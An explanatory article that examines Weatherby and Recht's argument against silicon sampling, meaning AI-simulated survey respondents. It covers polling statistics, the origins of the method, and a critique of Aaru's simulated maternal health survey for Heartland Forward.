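# Weatherby and Recht's case against silicon sampling

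## The essay, and how AI-simulated surveys work

Silicon sampling is the practice of asking an AI language model to answer survey questions as if it were many different people, and treating the answers as a sample of public opinion. Leif Weatherby, who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University, and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized the practice in a guest essay in The New York Times on 6 April 2026. The essay first ran as "It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling" and was later retitled "This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good", the title Recht (2026) uses in *Frontiers in Making up People*.

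Weatherby and Recht argue that polling data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans", so model-generated answers cannot stand in for public opinion. They say that presenting these answers as poll findings will damage an already broken information system and "sow distrust". Both quotations come from Tangermann's report on the essay for the technology site Futurism, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*. Weatherby and Recht wrote the essay in response to a March 2026 Axios story that presented the output of a simulation company, Aaru, as the views of real Americans.

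### How an ordinary poll works

Suppose a pollster wants to know what share of dentists recommend sugarless gum, the example in Recht (2026), in *Polls Without People*. Asking every dentist is impractical, so the pollster asks a random sample. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, define this as a sample in which every member of the population has an equal chance of selection. The average answer in such a sample will usually land close to the average in the population, and statisticians can work out how close. The standard formula, as Langer (2025), in *ABC News' polling methodology and standards*, gives it, is:

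margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The n is the number of people interviewed. The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, which represents a population split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the case where chance error is largest. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if the pollster ran the same poll 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. For 600 people, the square root of 0.25 / 600 is about 0.0204, and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If 52% of the 600 dentists recommend the gum, the true figure probably lies between 48% and 56%.

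The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so a few hundred people can be enough for a survey of a whole country. Cutting the margin from 4 points to 2 takes 2,400 interviews, four times as many. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a poll of 1,067 people, which has a margin of 3 points overall but 8 points for its 160 or so Hispanic respondents.

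All of this assumes a truly random sample, and pollsters never get one, because some people are hard to reach and many refuse. So they weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others until the sample matches the population on known traits. Say graduates make up half of a sample but only 35% of adults, and that 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else approve of a policy. The raw result is 50% approval. Weighted to the true shares it is 47%. The correction works only if the graduates who answered think like the graduates who didn't, and likewise for everyone else. Enns and Marshall give a case where it backfires: if the less educated people who take a political survey are unusually interested in politics, counting them more heavily makes the public look more interested than it is. (Defenders of simulated polls make a good deal of this, since it means that ordinary polls rest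 partly on models too.)

Weighting also widens the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for a poll of 5,166 people that August gives a margin of 1.6 points, while the formula without weighting gives 1.4. The margin covers only chance in who gets sampled, not errors from badly worded questions, people the pollster couldn't reach, or wrong guesses about who will vote. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, from pollster G. Elliott Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, compares 10,443 American general-election polls with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone, so a poll's stated margin is best read as the minimum error to expect.

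### How silicon sampling works

Silicon sampling replaces the people who answer a survey with an AI model, but keeps the questionnaire and the tally. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's polling newsletter, describes the simplest version. The researcher begins with a persona, a short description of an imaginary respondent. The newsletter's example is a white, college-educated woman who lives in Utah and makes $70,000 a year. The prompt to the model might read, "You are a white woman with a college degree. You live in Utah and earn $70,000 a year."

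The researcher puts a survey question below the persona, for instance whether she approves of the president's performance, along with the permitted answers: "approve", "disapprove" and "don't know". The model outputs one of these, and a program records it as the answer of one synthetic respondent. The program then repeats the process with the next persona, perhaps a retired Black man in Georgia, and continues through a few thousand personas. If 1,160 of 2,000 synthetic respondents disapprove, the topline is 58% disapproval.

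No one in Utah answers the question. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text, and the persona shifts those probabilities. Changing "Utah" to "Vermont" may make "approve" less likely. The shift reflects whatever associations the model learned from its training text. As Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) point out in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, that text contains thousands of published results on approval of Donald Trump, but far less on a question that no pollster has asked before.

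The recipe also treats each output as a random draw from the answers that people of that type would give, but chatbots are bad at making random draws. In one experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model could correctly describe a 70–30 split between two answers, but when asked 200 separate times to pick one, it picked the more common answer every time. A sample built that way would contain none of the less common answers. One alternative is to ask for the probabilities directly. Morris and colleagues, who work with the survey firm Verasight, had a model estimate how likely each persona was to give each answer (for example, 65% approve, 30% disapprove, 5% don't know) and then combined the estimates.

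Extra personas cost almost nothing, so a silicon sample can be as large as its maker likes. But the margin of error formula does not apply to it, because the formula measures the chance error from interviewing some people and not others. If a model is wrong about college-educated women in Utah, simulating more of them will not reduce the error.

Commercial versions are more elaborate. According to Silver Bulletin, Aaru gives each simulated person news that someone of that description would be likely to consume. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center argues that this helps because a model that looks up current coverage before answering need not depend entirely on old training data. Another company, Electric Twin, adds its clients' data about the audience they want to imitate. Its co-founder Ben Warner told Silver Bulletin that the task is to take a lot of data on, for instance, 5,000 people and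 predict how they would answer another question.

That comes close to a digital twin. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines one as a language model combined with rich information about one person to mimic that person's behavior. A researcher can ask the twin and the real person the same new question and compare their answers. That test isn't possible for the Utah woman above, because she is a type and not a real individual. The term is used loosely, though, and Morris and colleagues apply it to simulated respondents of any kind.

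### Where the method came from

Political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University introduced the term "silicon sampling" and the basic method in *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which the journal Political Analysis published in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Language models are often criticized for absorbing the biases of their training text. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that a suitable description can call up the right one. They named this property algorithmic fidelity and defined it as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in human groups.

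An obvious difficulty is that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. Argyle and colleagues dealt with it by splitting the problem in two. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory, their term for a persona. The share of the public voting a given way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

summed over all the backstories. P(B) is how common each kind of person is, and P(V | B) is how likely that kind of person is to vote that way. They took P(B) from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, by writing one backstory for each real participant. Only P(V | B) came from GPT-3. This corrects the mix of people in the sample. It does nothing for a model that misjudges how those people vote, and Argyle and colleagues state the condition openly: the method works as long as the model gets P(V | B) right.

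They tested this by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "In [year], I voted for..." after each backstory and comparing the results with the votes the same ANES participants had reported.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes matched | Matched among independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
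| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

These figures are impressive for a 2020 model, but the backstories included each person's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most votes. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, while for independents in 2020 it did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict. The simulated Republican share was also least accurate for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after GPT-3's training data ended in 2019. It was off by 6 points, although the backstories for that year also lacked two items that the earlier ones had.

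Another test in the same paper used a mock interview. GPT-3 received a real participant's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and had to supply the twelfth. The associations between answers, such as how closely party goes with vote, were close to the human ones, but the overall percentages for each answer did not always match. In the appendix, 52% of the simulated voters chose someone other than Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, compared with 8% of the human voters. The same model had produced a believable Trump share for the same election when the researchers phrased the task differently. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, later studied such choices by varying the model, its settings, the amount of detail in the persona and how the answer scale was presented.

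Argyle and colleagues recommended that researchers use silicon samples to try out question wordings and find promising hypotheses before paying for human participants. They also wrote, more ambitiously, of using models "in the absence of human data", and the Times essay is about this second use. The evidence since then is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, some of which found close agreement with human answers while others found distorted pictures of particular groups.

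### Why it appeals

Real respondents have become very hard to get. The response rate for Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018 (Strength In Numbers, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) partly attributes the decline to robocalls, which then numbered an estimated 3.4 billion a month. Enns and Marshall put response rates for the most rigorous random-sample surveys today at 1.6% to 3.4%, though AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports 7.4%.

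These rates can be confusing because a pollster may also report a much higher one. In Pew's August 2026 poll, 92% of the people invited took the survey, but they were already members of a standing panel. The rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it.

Slow, persistent surveying still works. For a reference survey, Pew Research Center (2026) had a contractor write to people at home, mail a paper questionnaire to those who did not respond online, and offer a telephone line. The response rate was 30%, and the fieldwork ran from 30 January to 18 June 2026. That is too slow for a newspaper that wants to know what voters thought of last night's debate.

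A low response rate reliably makes a poll more expensive, but does not by itself make it wrong. Pew's studies between 1997 and 2016 found little relationship between response rates and accuracy, though all of them predate today's rates. Pew pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. At that rate, payments for the August poll would come to about $57,000, before any staff or postage costs. Morris and colleagues put the cost of 15,000 interviews on Verasight's cheaper panel at $65,000 to $70,000, or roughly $4.50 each. Argyle and colleagues ran 15,626 queries for their voting study for $75, or about half a cent each. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since an interview covers a whole questionnaire and each query yielded a single answer, but even a fifty-question simulated survey would cost only about 25 cents per respondent at that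 rate.

In the passage that Tangermann quotes, Weatherby and Recht call the idea of silicon sampling "simple and tantalizing" and say it attracts polling companies because it takes "a small fraction of the cost and time" of a traditional poll. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink says that its simulations are faster, cheaper and more accurate than polls. Silver Bulletin's writer accepts that they are faster and cheaper but doubts that they are more accurate.

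## What Weatherby and Recht argue, and which uses they reject

Weatherby and Recht object to silicon sampling because it leaves out the people whose opinions a poll should report, adds to the bias that polls already have, and makes people trust published information less. They also think the problem is urgent. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, quotes their remark that silicon sampling is "suddenly everywhere". Tangermann reports that they point to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Aaru and similar companies are raising, and to partnerships with Stanford University and the polling company Gallup.

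The three objections need different evidence. More accurate models, for instance, would address the objection about bias but might do nothing about the objection that nobody asked the public.

### Asking nobody

Their central argument runs as follows:

- Premise: public opinion data has value only insofar as it summarizes what actual people believe.
- Premise: a silicon sample contains no answers from actual people.
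- Conclusion: a silicon sample has no value as public opinion data, and nobody should present it as what the public thinks.

The premise about value is close to the wording Tangermann quotes. The rest follows the summary of the essay's core concern in a company blog post, Echo Group's *Public Opinion Requires the Public* (2026).

This reasoning doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose a columnist happens to guess correctly that 52% of dentists recommend sugarless gum. The columnist still hasn't surveyed any dentists, so a reader who wants to know what dentists think has no reason to rely on the number.

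The Ash Center essay contains an objection to the premise that no people are involved. Language models learn from what millions of people have written, so questioning one is similar in spirit to analyzing social media, which campaigns have done for a decade or more. A model's output depends on human opinions in a way that the columnist's guess may not. But those people wrote for their own reasons, at different times, and mostly about other things. The essay also presents as an advantage that a researcher can ask the model questions "no one has ever posted about before". On those questions the model has to extrapolate, and its answers are least connected to anyone's actual opinion.

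### Adding to the bias

The argument about bias is known from paraphrases of the essay, and in outline it is this:

- Premise: ordinary polls are expensive and hard to do well, and they are still prone to bias.
- Premise: silicon sampling replaces the human answers with the output of a model that has biases of its own.
- Conclusion: the shortcut makes polling's bias problem worse.

Weatherby and Recht's conclusion doesn't follow from their premises alone. They also need evidence that the models' errors are larger than the polls' errors or add to them. If a poll overstated the president's approval by 4 points because people who disapprove tend to hang up, a model that was wrong by only 2 points would be an improvement, whatever the source of its error.

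Much of the evidence supports Weatherby and Recht. Courtney Kennedy, vice president of methods and innovation at Pew Research Center, says studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that in the early experiments he had heard about, simulated respondents were never as racist, sexist or negative as real ones. Morris and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that simulated respondents could not replace human ones "in any way we've tried".

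The errors may also accumulate, because a model that has learned from published polls can pick up their mistakes, and a silicon sample includes no new respondents whose answers might expose them. Pollsters usually compare their samples with the census, which lets them see, for example, that they have too few young men. That check doesn't help here, because the researcher can choose personas that match the census.

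### Spreading distrust

The last argument concerns what happens after publication:

- Premise: people use polls to learn what the rest of the public thinks.
- Premise: a simulated finding that someone passes off as a poll looks like a real one, although it reports nobody's opinion.
- Conclusion: publishing such findings will worsen the information people rely on and make them more distrustful.

Tangermann quotes Weatherby and Recht's warning that "pure fictions" are close to being treated as scientific and political knowledge. Tangermann also quotes their warning that silicon sampling can "influence public opinion itself, rather than merely to report what the public thinks". This could happen if a news story based on simulated responses says that most people support a policy, and some undecided readers start to support it as a result. A later poll of real people would then partly reflect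 the simulation's influence.

Distrust is a separate harm from false information because it can arise even when the simulated figure is correct. A reader who learns that "a majority of people" in a news story meant a majority of AI personas may feel deceived and be more suspicious of the next real poll.

How far this will go depends on how readers respond, and people in the industry disagree about it. Joseph Wright, co-founder of the simulation company Semilattice, told Key that simulations will earn trust by being right repeatedly, as weather forecasts have. But checking a simulated figure for how many people trust their doctors means asking people, which is the expense the simulation was supposed to avoid, while anyone can check a weather forecast by looking outside the next day. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies AI simulations of human behavior at Princeton, told Key that trust with the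 public "hasn't been negotiated yet".

The argument is weaker for private uses. Key points out that a company or campaign that relies on a bad simulation internally suffers the consequences itself, in a failed product or a lost election, whereas everyone else suffers them when a government does the same. Even Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building simulated voters for canvassers, told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work, because it lacks credibility.

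### Lippmann and the pictures in people's heads

In the October post on silicon sampling, Recht writes that "100 years after Walter Lippmann" there is still no satisfactory account of what it means to measure public opinion. He is referring to the American journalist's book *Public Opinion* (Lippmann, 1922), which people still cite in arguments about the press and democracy.

Lippmann starts from the idea that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, which may differ a good deal from the world itself. The opening chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, begins in 1914 on an island where a few English, French and German people lived. The island had no telegraph cable, and the British mail steamer came once every sixty days. When the islanders met the boat in mid-September, they expected to hear the verdict in a French murder trial. They learned instead that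 their countries had been at war for more than six weeks.

Lippmann defines "Public Opinion with capital letters" as the pictures that groups act on, or that individuals act on in a group's name. He then lists what keeps people from the facts, including censorship, limited social contact, lack of time for public affairs, and the need to compress events into very short messages.

These ideas can support a case for surveys. A senator also has a picture of the voters, and limited social contact distorts it. Asking a random sample can correct that picture, because some voters will give answers the senator did not expect. A simulation gives the senator another picture, which a model has built from older material.

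Lippmann's 1922 book is a poor authority for this case, though, partly because it predates modern sample surveys. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* says that George Gallup founded the American Institute of Public Opinion in 1935 and that "scientific" polling emerged with the presidential election a year later.

Lippmann also had a different remedy: he wanted a specialized class of experts to analyze information for society, because he thought the problem was that people had the world wrong. A survey doesn't correct people's mistaken beliefs. A poll of the islanders in early September 1914 might have accurately found that nearly all of them believed their countries were at peace, but they would still have been wrong about the war.

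The hope that surveys could repair democracy owes more to Gallup. The New York Review of Books quotes Gallup's promise that, with polls, "the will of the majority of citizens can be ascertained at all times". Lippmann's faith in experts even sits awkwardly with Recht's own complaints about polling. In an earlier October post, Recht objects that surveys increasingly reflect "what experts believe about society" because statistical models do so much of the work. (Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, puts the point about models in the title.)

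### Would the argument survive a perfect simulation?

Suppose a simulation always gave the same topline as asking every adult in the country, for any question on any day. Would Weatherby and Recht's central argument still imply that its results are worthless as public opinion data?

That depends on what counts as a summary of people's beliefs. The argument fails if a summary only has to match those beliefs, because the perfect simulation would qualify. If a summary has to be drawn from people's own answers, the argument holds, but Weatherby and Recht would then need to explain why the origin of a correct number matters. A town council that wants to know whether residents would pay for a swimming pool could use a correct number from either source equally well.

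In Pew's Q&A of May 2026, Kennedy accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. But she calls it "a core philosophical point of polling" that pollsters put their questions to real people, and says that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. Her reason agrees with Weatherby and Recht's premise about value and doesn't depend on the models being bad. Natalie Jackson, a vice president at the research firm GQR Insights, told Silver Bulletin that politics should stay away from the method because pollsters are trying to "represent the voice of the people". James He, who co-founded a company that sells simulated audiences, told Key that anyone who wants to be effective in a democracy "should speak to real people".

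Morris retells an Isaac Asimov story that tests the same intuition. Each year a computer called Multivac picks the most representative citizen in America, interviews only that person, infers how everyone else would vote, and fills every elected office without an election. Most readers would object to this even if Multivac never made a mistake, because voting is a way to exercise power as well as a source of information.

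Unlike a vote, however, a poll decides nothing, and almost nobody takes part. Kennedy herself says that any one person's chance of selection for a Pew survey is "tiny". An ordinary poll therefore already infers nearly everyone's views from the answers of strangers. The argument that polls give people a voice still has some force, since random selection gives almost every adult a chance of being heard, and those chosen can say things no one anticipated. But it can't show that a perfectly accurate figure is worthless, and it matters much less for a survey about breakfast cereal than for one about health policy.

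A more practical reason is that nobody could know the simulation was perfect without asking people. If it matched real surveys on 500 questions, that would be good evidence that it would match on similar questions, but much weaker evidence that it would match on questions about an event that happened yesterday. Someone would have to keep running real polls to check whether the simulation still worked, so it could reduce the number of polls but not replace them all.

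The claim that opinion data has value "only" as a summary of real people's beliefs is therefore too strong if it means the figures must always come from their answers. But a simulated result does get its credibility from earlier answers by real people, and loses it as the question moves away from what those people were asked. Recht's October post doesn't settle what a perfect simulation would be worth as opinion data. Recht describes its appeal to a social scientist, who could change people's backgrounds and circumstances at will and watch how they respond. Recht then says there is no reason to think today's "digital twins" are accurate simulations at all.

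### Measurement and prediction

In the same post, Recht distinguishes measurement from forecasting, which helps explain why people who seem to disagree about silicon sampling are often talking about different things. For Recht, a measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast is about an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The number of ballots for a candidate is a hard quantity because officials will eventually count them. The share of likely voters who "would vote" for the candidate today is much less definite, because no election is being held today.

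Recht does not object in principle to using a model for prediction, and points out that nobody has to interview voters to forecast an election. Many experts predict elections from what they call fundamentals, such as presidential approval, economic growth and which candidate already holds office. Recht thinks pollsters could probably drop their interviews and rely on models like these. The result would likely predict the election very well, "but it is not a measurement". At least for these election models, then, Recht does not think accuracy is enough to make a prediction a measurement.

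Recht writes that language models are "excellent" for prediction, and that the academic disagreements are all about measurement and interpretation. In a follow-up post, *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) describes how a graduate class at Berkeley responded to two sales pitches for silicon sampling. Most of the class felt comfortable with it as part of a prediction system. For example, a company building a recommendation system could have a model label examples while "pretending to be a plumber" and then while "pretending to be a schoolteacher", train the system on those labels, and test it on real users. Recht writes that if the system passes its tests, "it doesn't matter if it accurately models people".

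The other pitch is that simulations can help people understand human behavior without talking to humans. Recht compares this to the work of Jay Forrester, an engineer who turned to social science and wrote in 1971 about using computer simulations to guide public policy. Forrester concluded from his model of cities that well-intentioned programs such as low-cost housing caused urban decay. Recht suggests that this result may simply have matched Forrester's politics. A later version of the approach led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book of dire predictions that sold 12 million copies. Recht says those predictions did not come true.

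Recht borrows an explanation for the appeal of such models from the historian Kevin Baker. The simulation felt real because people could adjust the settings and watch different futures unfold. A chatbot can have a similar effect. A researcher questions a simulated plumber, finds the replies believable, and starts to trust the simulation, even though no real plumber has confirmed them. Hagner made a related complaint, telling Silver Bulletin that using the method means "asking the machine to tell you what you already believe".

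Recht's distinction also raises a problem for ordinary polls. A survey can count how many people say "approve", but one person may approve of the president's economic policy while another is only being loyal to a party. Recht says that a survey does not reveal what such an answer means. When a Pew study found differences between simulated and human answers, he asked which was right, and whether anyone should trust the online panel. Such doubts about human surveys seem to weaken the case for preferring them, which Recht made as a co-author of the April essay. The two positions are compatible if measurement means only recording what people say when asked. Unlike a silicon sample, a survey does that, even when the meaning of the answers is unclear.

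Most poll questions are never checked against a vote, but elections occasionally provide a check. In *Less Popular Than Coal*, Recht (2026) calls elections a "muddled" measurement of public opinion but probably the only real one available. The post appeared the day after the November 2026 elections, when nearly fifty ballot measures on building data centers all looked set to go against further construction. Polls that summer had found that people would rather live near a coal plant than a data center, and Recht took the votes as confirmation that the feeling was real. The check is loose because the polls and ballot measures didn't ask identical questions.

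Gallup seems to have valued election forecasts for this reason. According to The Living Library, Gallup thought they probably served "no great social purpose" and made them only because there was no other way to prove that the surveys were accurate. A silicon sample that predicts an election well would pass the same kind of test, but a researcher would still have to argue that its accuracy carries over to questions on which nobody votes.

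### What a model cannot find out

The case for measurement is strongest when opinion has changed recently. In Silver Bulletin's article of April 2026, Nate Silver cites young Black men who voted for Trump, whom pollsters find hard to reach. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past data, but if those views shift, Silver writes, "you're not going to detect it" without reaching them directly. According to the article, silicon sampling "produces no new data" because it only predicts what a poll would find.

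Suppose that the president's approval in this group falls from 70% to 50% within a month, and nobody reports it. A model that relies on older material will still give a figure near 70%. A poll of 300 of these men would have a margin of error of about 6 points and would easily detect the change. But an ordinary national poll might include only ten of them, for a margin of about 31 points, and could also miss it. Silver therefore advises a campaign to go "the extra mile" to find a representative sample of such voters. He adds that as AI makes statistical inference cheaper, original data becomes more valuable by comparison.

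Simulation companies can partly answer this by giving their models current news. If journalists have reported the shift, the model may reflect it, but in that case someone else has already asked people. The model might also infer a shift from its causes, such as a jump in gas prices. That prediction could be good, but only new evidence from the people concerned would show whether it was right. Reactions to unprecedented events are even harder to predict. Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling company Convergent Opinion, asked Key to imagine party leaders running around Westminster in chicken costumes and hitting people. Smith said a language model has "no sort of reference point" for how voters would react.

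Ben Warner of Electric Twin told Silver Bulletin that polling and simulation are different tools, like a hammer and a saw, and that it is a mistake to expect a new tool to work like the old ones or replace them. He said that other data sources would probably not be more accurate than asking people who they will vote for, but that Electric Twin's system would be useful for modeling turnout. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks simulation has no uses, and it concedes most of what Silver says. It doesn't help companies that sell simulation as a replacement for polls. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh, for one, told CNBC that it is challenging to tell someone that Aaru will predict human behavior more accurately than they can, "even when you talk to your customers directly".

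### Which uses they reject

Weatherby and Recht reportedly reject replacing people with simulations in polls that guide policy, politics and social science. Recht's later posts discuss particular uses in more detail, but Recht wrote them alone, so they don't show what Weatherby thinks.

| Use | Stated position | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers in place of people in polls that guide policy, politics and social science | Weatherby and Recht reject it | Reports on the April essay |
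| Studying human behavior without talking to people | Recht criticizes it | Post of 3 November |
| Prediction systems that developers test against real outcomes | Recht accepts them | Posts of 29 October and 3 November |
| Forecasting elections with models | Recht accepts the method but doubts the purpose | Posts of October and December |
| Trying out survey questions before interviewing people | No known statement | |
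| Samples that mix human and simulated respondents | No known statement | |
| Private market research and campaign planning | No known statement | |
| AI interviewers, or AI that sorts real people's written answers | No known statement | |

Recht is skeptical of all election forecasts, simulated or not. In *Off to the Races*, Recht (2026) describes them as mainly entertainment and hopes that silicon sampling will not come next. In December, in *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) was still unsure why anyone wants to forecast election results.

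Some of the uses on which Weatherby and Recht have no known statement are quite different from what the essay attacks. When an AI interviewer questions a real person, the opinions are still that person's, so the objection that nobody was asked doesn't apply. Testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents also doesn't produce a finding about the public, provided that the researcher then puts the questions to people.

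It is less clear whether Weatherby and Recht would reject private use by governments. Key raises the possibility that ministers could test budget measures on a simulated public instead of leaking them to see how voters react. Such a test would guide policy, which is one of the uses Weatherby and Recht reportedly reject. But nobody would be passing it off to the public as a poll, and neither of them is known to have said whether that makes a difference.

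## The maternal health survey that Axios reported

The survey in the Axios story came from Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Bentonville, Arkansas. On 19 March 2026 the group launched a campaign to halve, within five years, the rate at which American women die from pregnancy and childbirth. Its plan is in Heartland Forward's *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies America* (2026), and its evidence that the public wants action is in a short companion document, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026). Aaru produced the figures in the second document without interviewing anyone. These are the main ones:

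| Finding | Share of simulated respondents |
|---|---|
| Maternal mortality is a serious problem | 88% |
| Know that the US rate is higher than in peer nations | 43.6% |
| Support more federal funding to reduce it | 78.8% |
| Support expanding Medicaid coverage for care after birth | 75.7% |
| Support employers providing paid maternity leave | 79.2% |
| Trust physicians | 52.6% |
| Trust nurses | 52.1% |
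| Had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or someone close did | Nearly 60% |

The plan uses none of these numbers. Heartland Forward bases its proposals on death records, medical studies and cost estimates, so a reader can judge them without relying on Aaru. The simulation was meant to show that Americans already agree. The campaign had some success in Washington in May, when the US health department, HHS, announced an agreement with Heartland Forward to advance maternal health. Nothing suggests that the simulated figures played a part in the agreement.

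### What the document leaves out

Heartland Forward doesn't give the survey's sample size, dates or question wording, or the model that Aaru used. Its document is dated March 2026 and refers to "thousands of individuals". By comparison, Axios' *Thursday's health stories* (2026), which lists the Heartland Forward story, also includes a poll on weight-loss drugs that Axios ran with the research company Ipsos. For that poll, Axios gives a sample of 1,225 adults, interview dates of 6 to 9 March and a margin of error of 2.9 points.

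The missing wording matters most. Elsewhere in the document, the share who call maternal mortality "extremely serious" ranges from roughly one in four in Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas to over two in five in the Northeast and on the West Coast. So at least about half of the 88% must have chosen a milder answer. The headline is fair if that answer was "very serious", but overstates the concern in the simulated responses if it was "somewhat serious".

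The press release, Heartland Forward's *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), adds that Aaru used "targeted oversamples" in nine Southern states and examined fifteen segments of the population. Pollsters oversample a small group, interviewing more members than its size calls for, to reduce chance error in its results. Simulating extra Tennesseans doesn't help in that way. As FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, explained a week later in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), the extra responses are only more draws from the same model.

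Heartland Forward also announces a "bipartisan groundswell" in the press release and says that support holds "across political lines". But it defines the fifteen segments by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education, and neither document gives a figure for Democrats or Republicans. The closest figure is the 60.1% who would feel more confident if politicians handled the issue in a bipartisan way, though people can want that while disagreeing about what to do.

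Another claim is that majorities in every audience trust physicians and nurses, which is surprising when the overall figures are only 52.6% and 52.1%. Suppose exactly 52.1% of people in each of fifteen separate groups trusted nurses, and a pollster interviewed 300 people from each group. Any one group would have about a 23% chance of falling below half through sampling error, and the chance of all fifteen staying above half would be about 2%. This is only a rough guide because Aaru's segments overlap, so a woman in Tennessee could belong to several. A company can run a simulation until this noise disappears, so its results can look steadier than a poll's.

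The simulated groups may also have been too alike. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* summarizes academic research that mostly finds too little variation between simulated subgroups. But that can't be true of every question in this survey, since 51.1% of simulated Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, compared with 28.8% of simulated white respondents.

### Aaru and the claim to be free of bias

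Cameron Fink, Ned Koh and John Kessler founded Aaru in March 2024, when they were 18, 19 and 15. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients begs them to question*, reports that the company builds thousands of AI agents, each with an age, income, gender and zip code, and uses data such as credit card purchases and food-delivery orders. Its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY. In a December 2025 funding round, some investors bought shares at a $1 billion valuation and others at a lower one. Aaru's annual revenue was still under $10 million.

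In a note at the end of the survey document, Heartland Forward writes that Aaru's data has proven "exceptionally accurate", but cites no test. It adds that the approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects". The claims about fatigue and interviewer effects are fair, since a program doesn't tire during a long questionnaire and there is no interviewer to influence the answers.

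The claim about bias is wrong, and Silver Bulletin calls it "frankly preposterous". Roytburg cites a Cornell-led study in which four language models "flattened" simulated members of marginalized groups, portraying them as outsiders see them. If Aaru's model does the same, the large gap in concern between Black and white respondents may partly reflect a stereotype of what Black people would say. The gap may also be real, since Black women in America are about three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy or childbirth. Readers can't tell from the document how much of the gap is real.

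Neither Aaru nor Heartland Forward appears to have replied publicly to criticism of this survey. The closest thing to a reply is Koh's general case for simulation at a Fortune conference in June 2026. Koh said that "people lie" and often don't do what they tell a survey they will do. Koh's main example is an EY survey of 3,600 people in 30 countries, in which 82% said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20% to 30%. Aaru reran the survey blind, with simulated respondents only, and got roughly 40%.

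On these numbers, the simulation was more accurate than the survey, though it was still at least 10 points off. Silver Bulletin advises treating such comparisons from Aaru and EY skeptically, because nobody made a prediction ahead of time. The example also depends on an outcome that can be counted, namely whether heirs keep the wealth manager. Most of the maternal health questions have no such outcome. Koh says that Aaru trains its models on behavior because survey answers would introduce survey bias. That is sensible for predicting what people will buy, but it is hard to see what behavior would show whether 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious problem.

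### An experience that nobody had

The document's strangest claim is that nearly 60% of respondents "report" that they or someone close to them had complications during pregnancy or childbirth.

Most of the other questions are about opinions, where Aaru can at least argue that its model estimates what a certain kind of person would say, but this one is about something that happened. A real 34-year-old woman in rural Arkansas with a household income of $40,000 knows whether she had dangerously high blood pressure while pregnant, and probably knows whether her sister did. When a persona is given the same description, nothing in it settles the answer, so the model has to make one up based on its training text and whatever other data Aaru supplies. If the output is "yes" for 60 of 100 such personas, 60% is a guess at how common these experiences are.

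In principle, a company could build an agent from a real patient's medical records and have it look up the answer, but Heartland Forward mentions only "demographic and behavioral data". A record of someone's card purchases, for example, is a poor guide to what happened in the delivery room. The question is also about the patient's friends, whom the medical records wouldn't cover.

The guess may still be good. *New survey illustrates scale of maternal health crisis in Georgia* (Grinspan, 2023) describes a survey of more than 1,400 real Georgians, in which 57% of all respondents and 65% of rural ones had experienced complications or knew someone who had. Aaru's figures were nearly 60% overall and 67.7% for rural respondents.

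That is close, but Georgia is one state, and "know someone" covers more people than "someone close". The Georgia results had also been public for more than two years, so Aaru's model may have learned from them or from similar surveys. If so, its result partly repeats older survey answers, such as those from Georgia, and is not entirely new evidence about the country.
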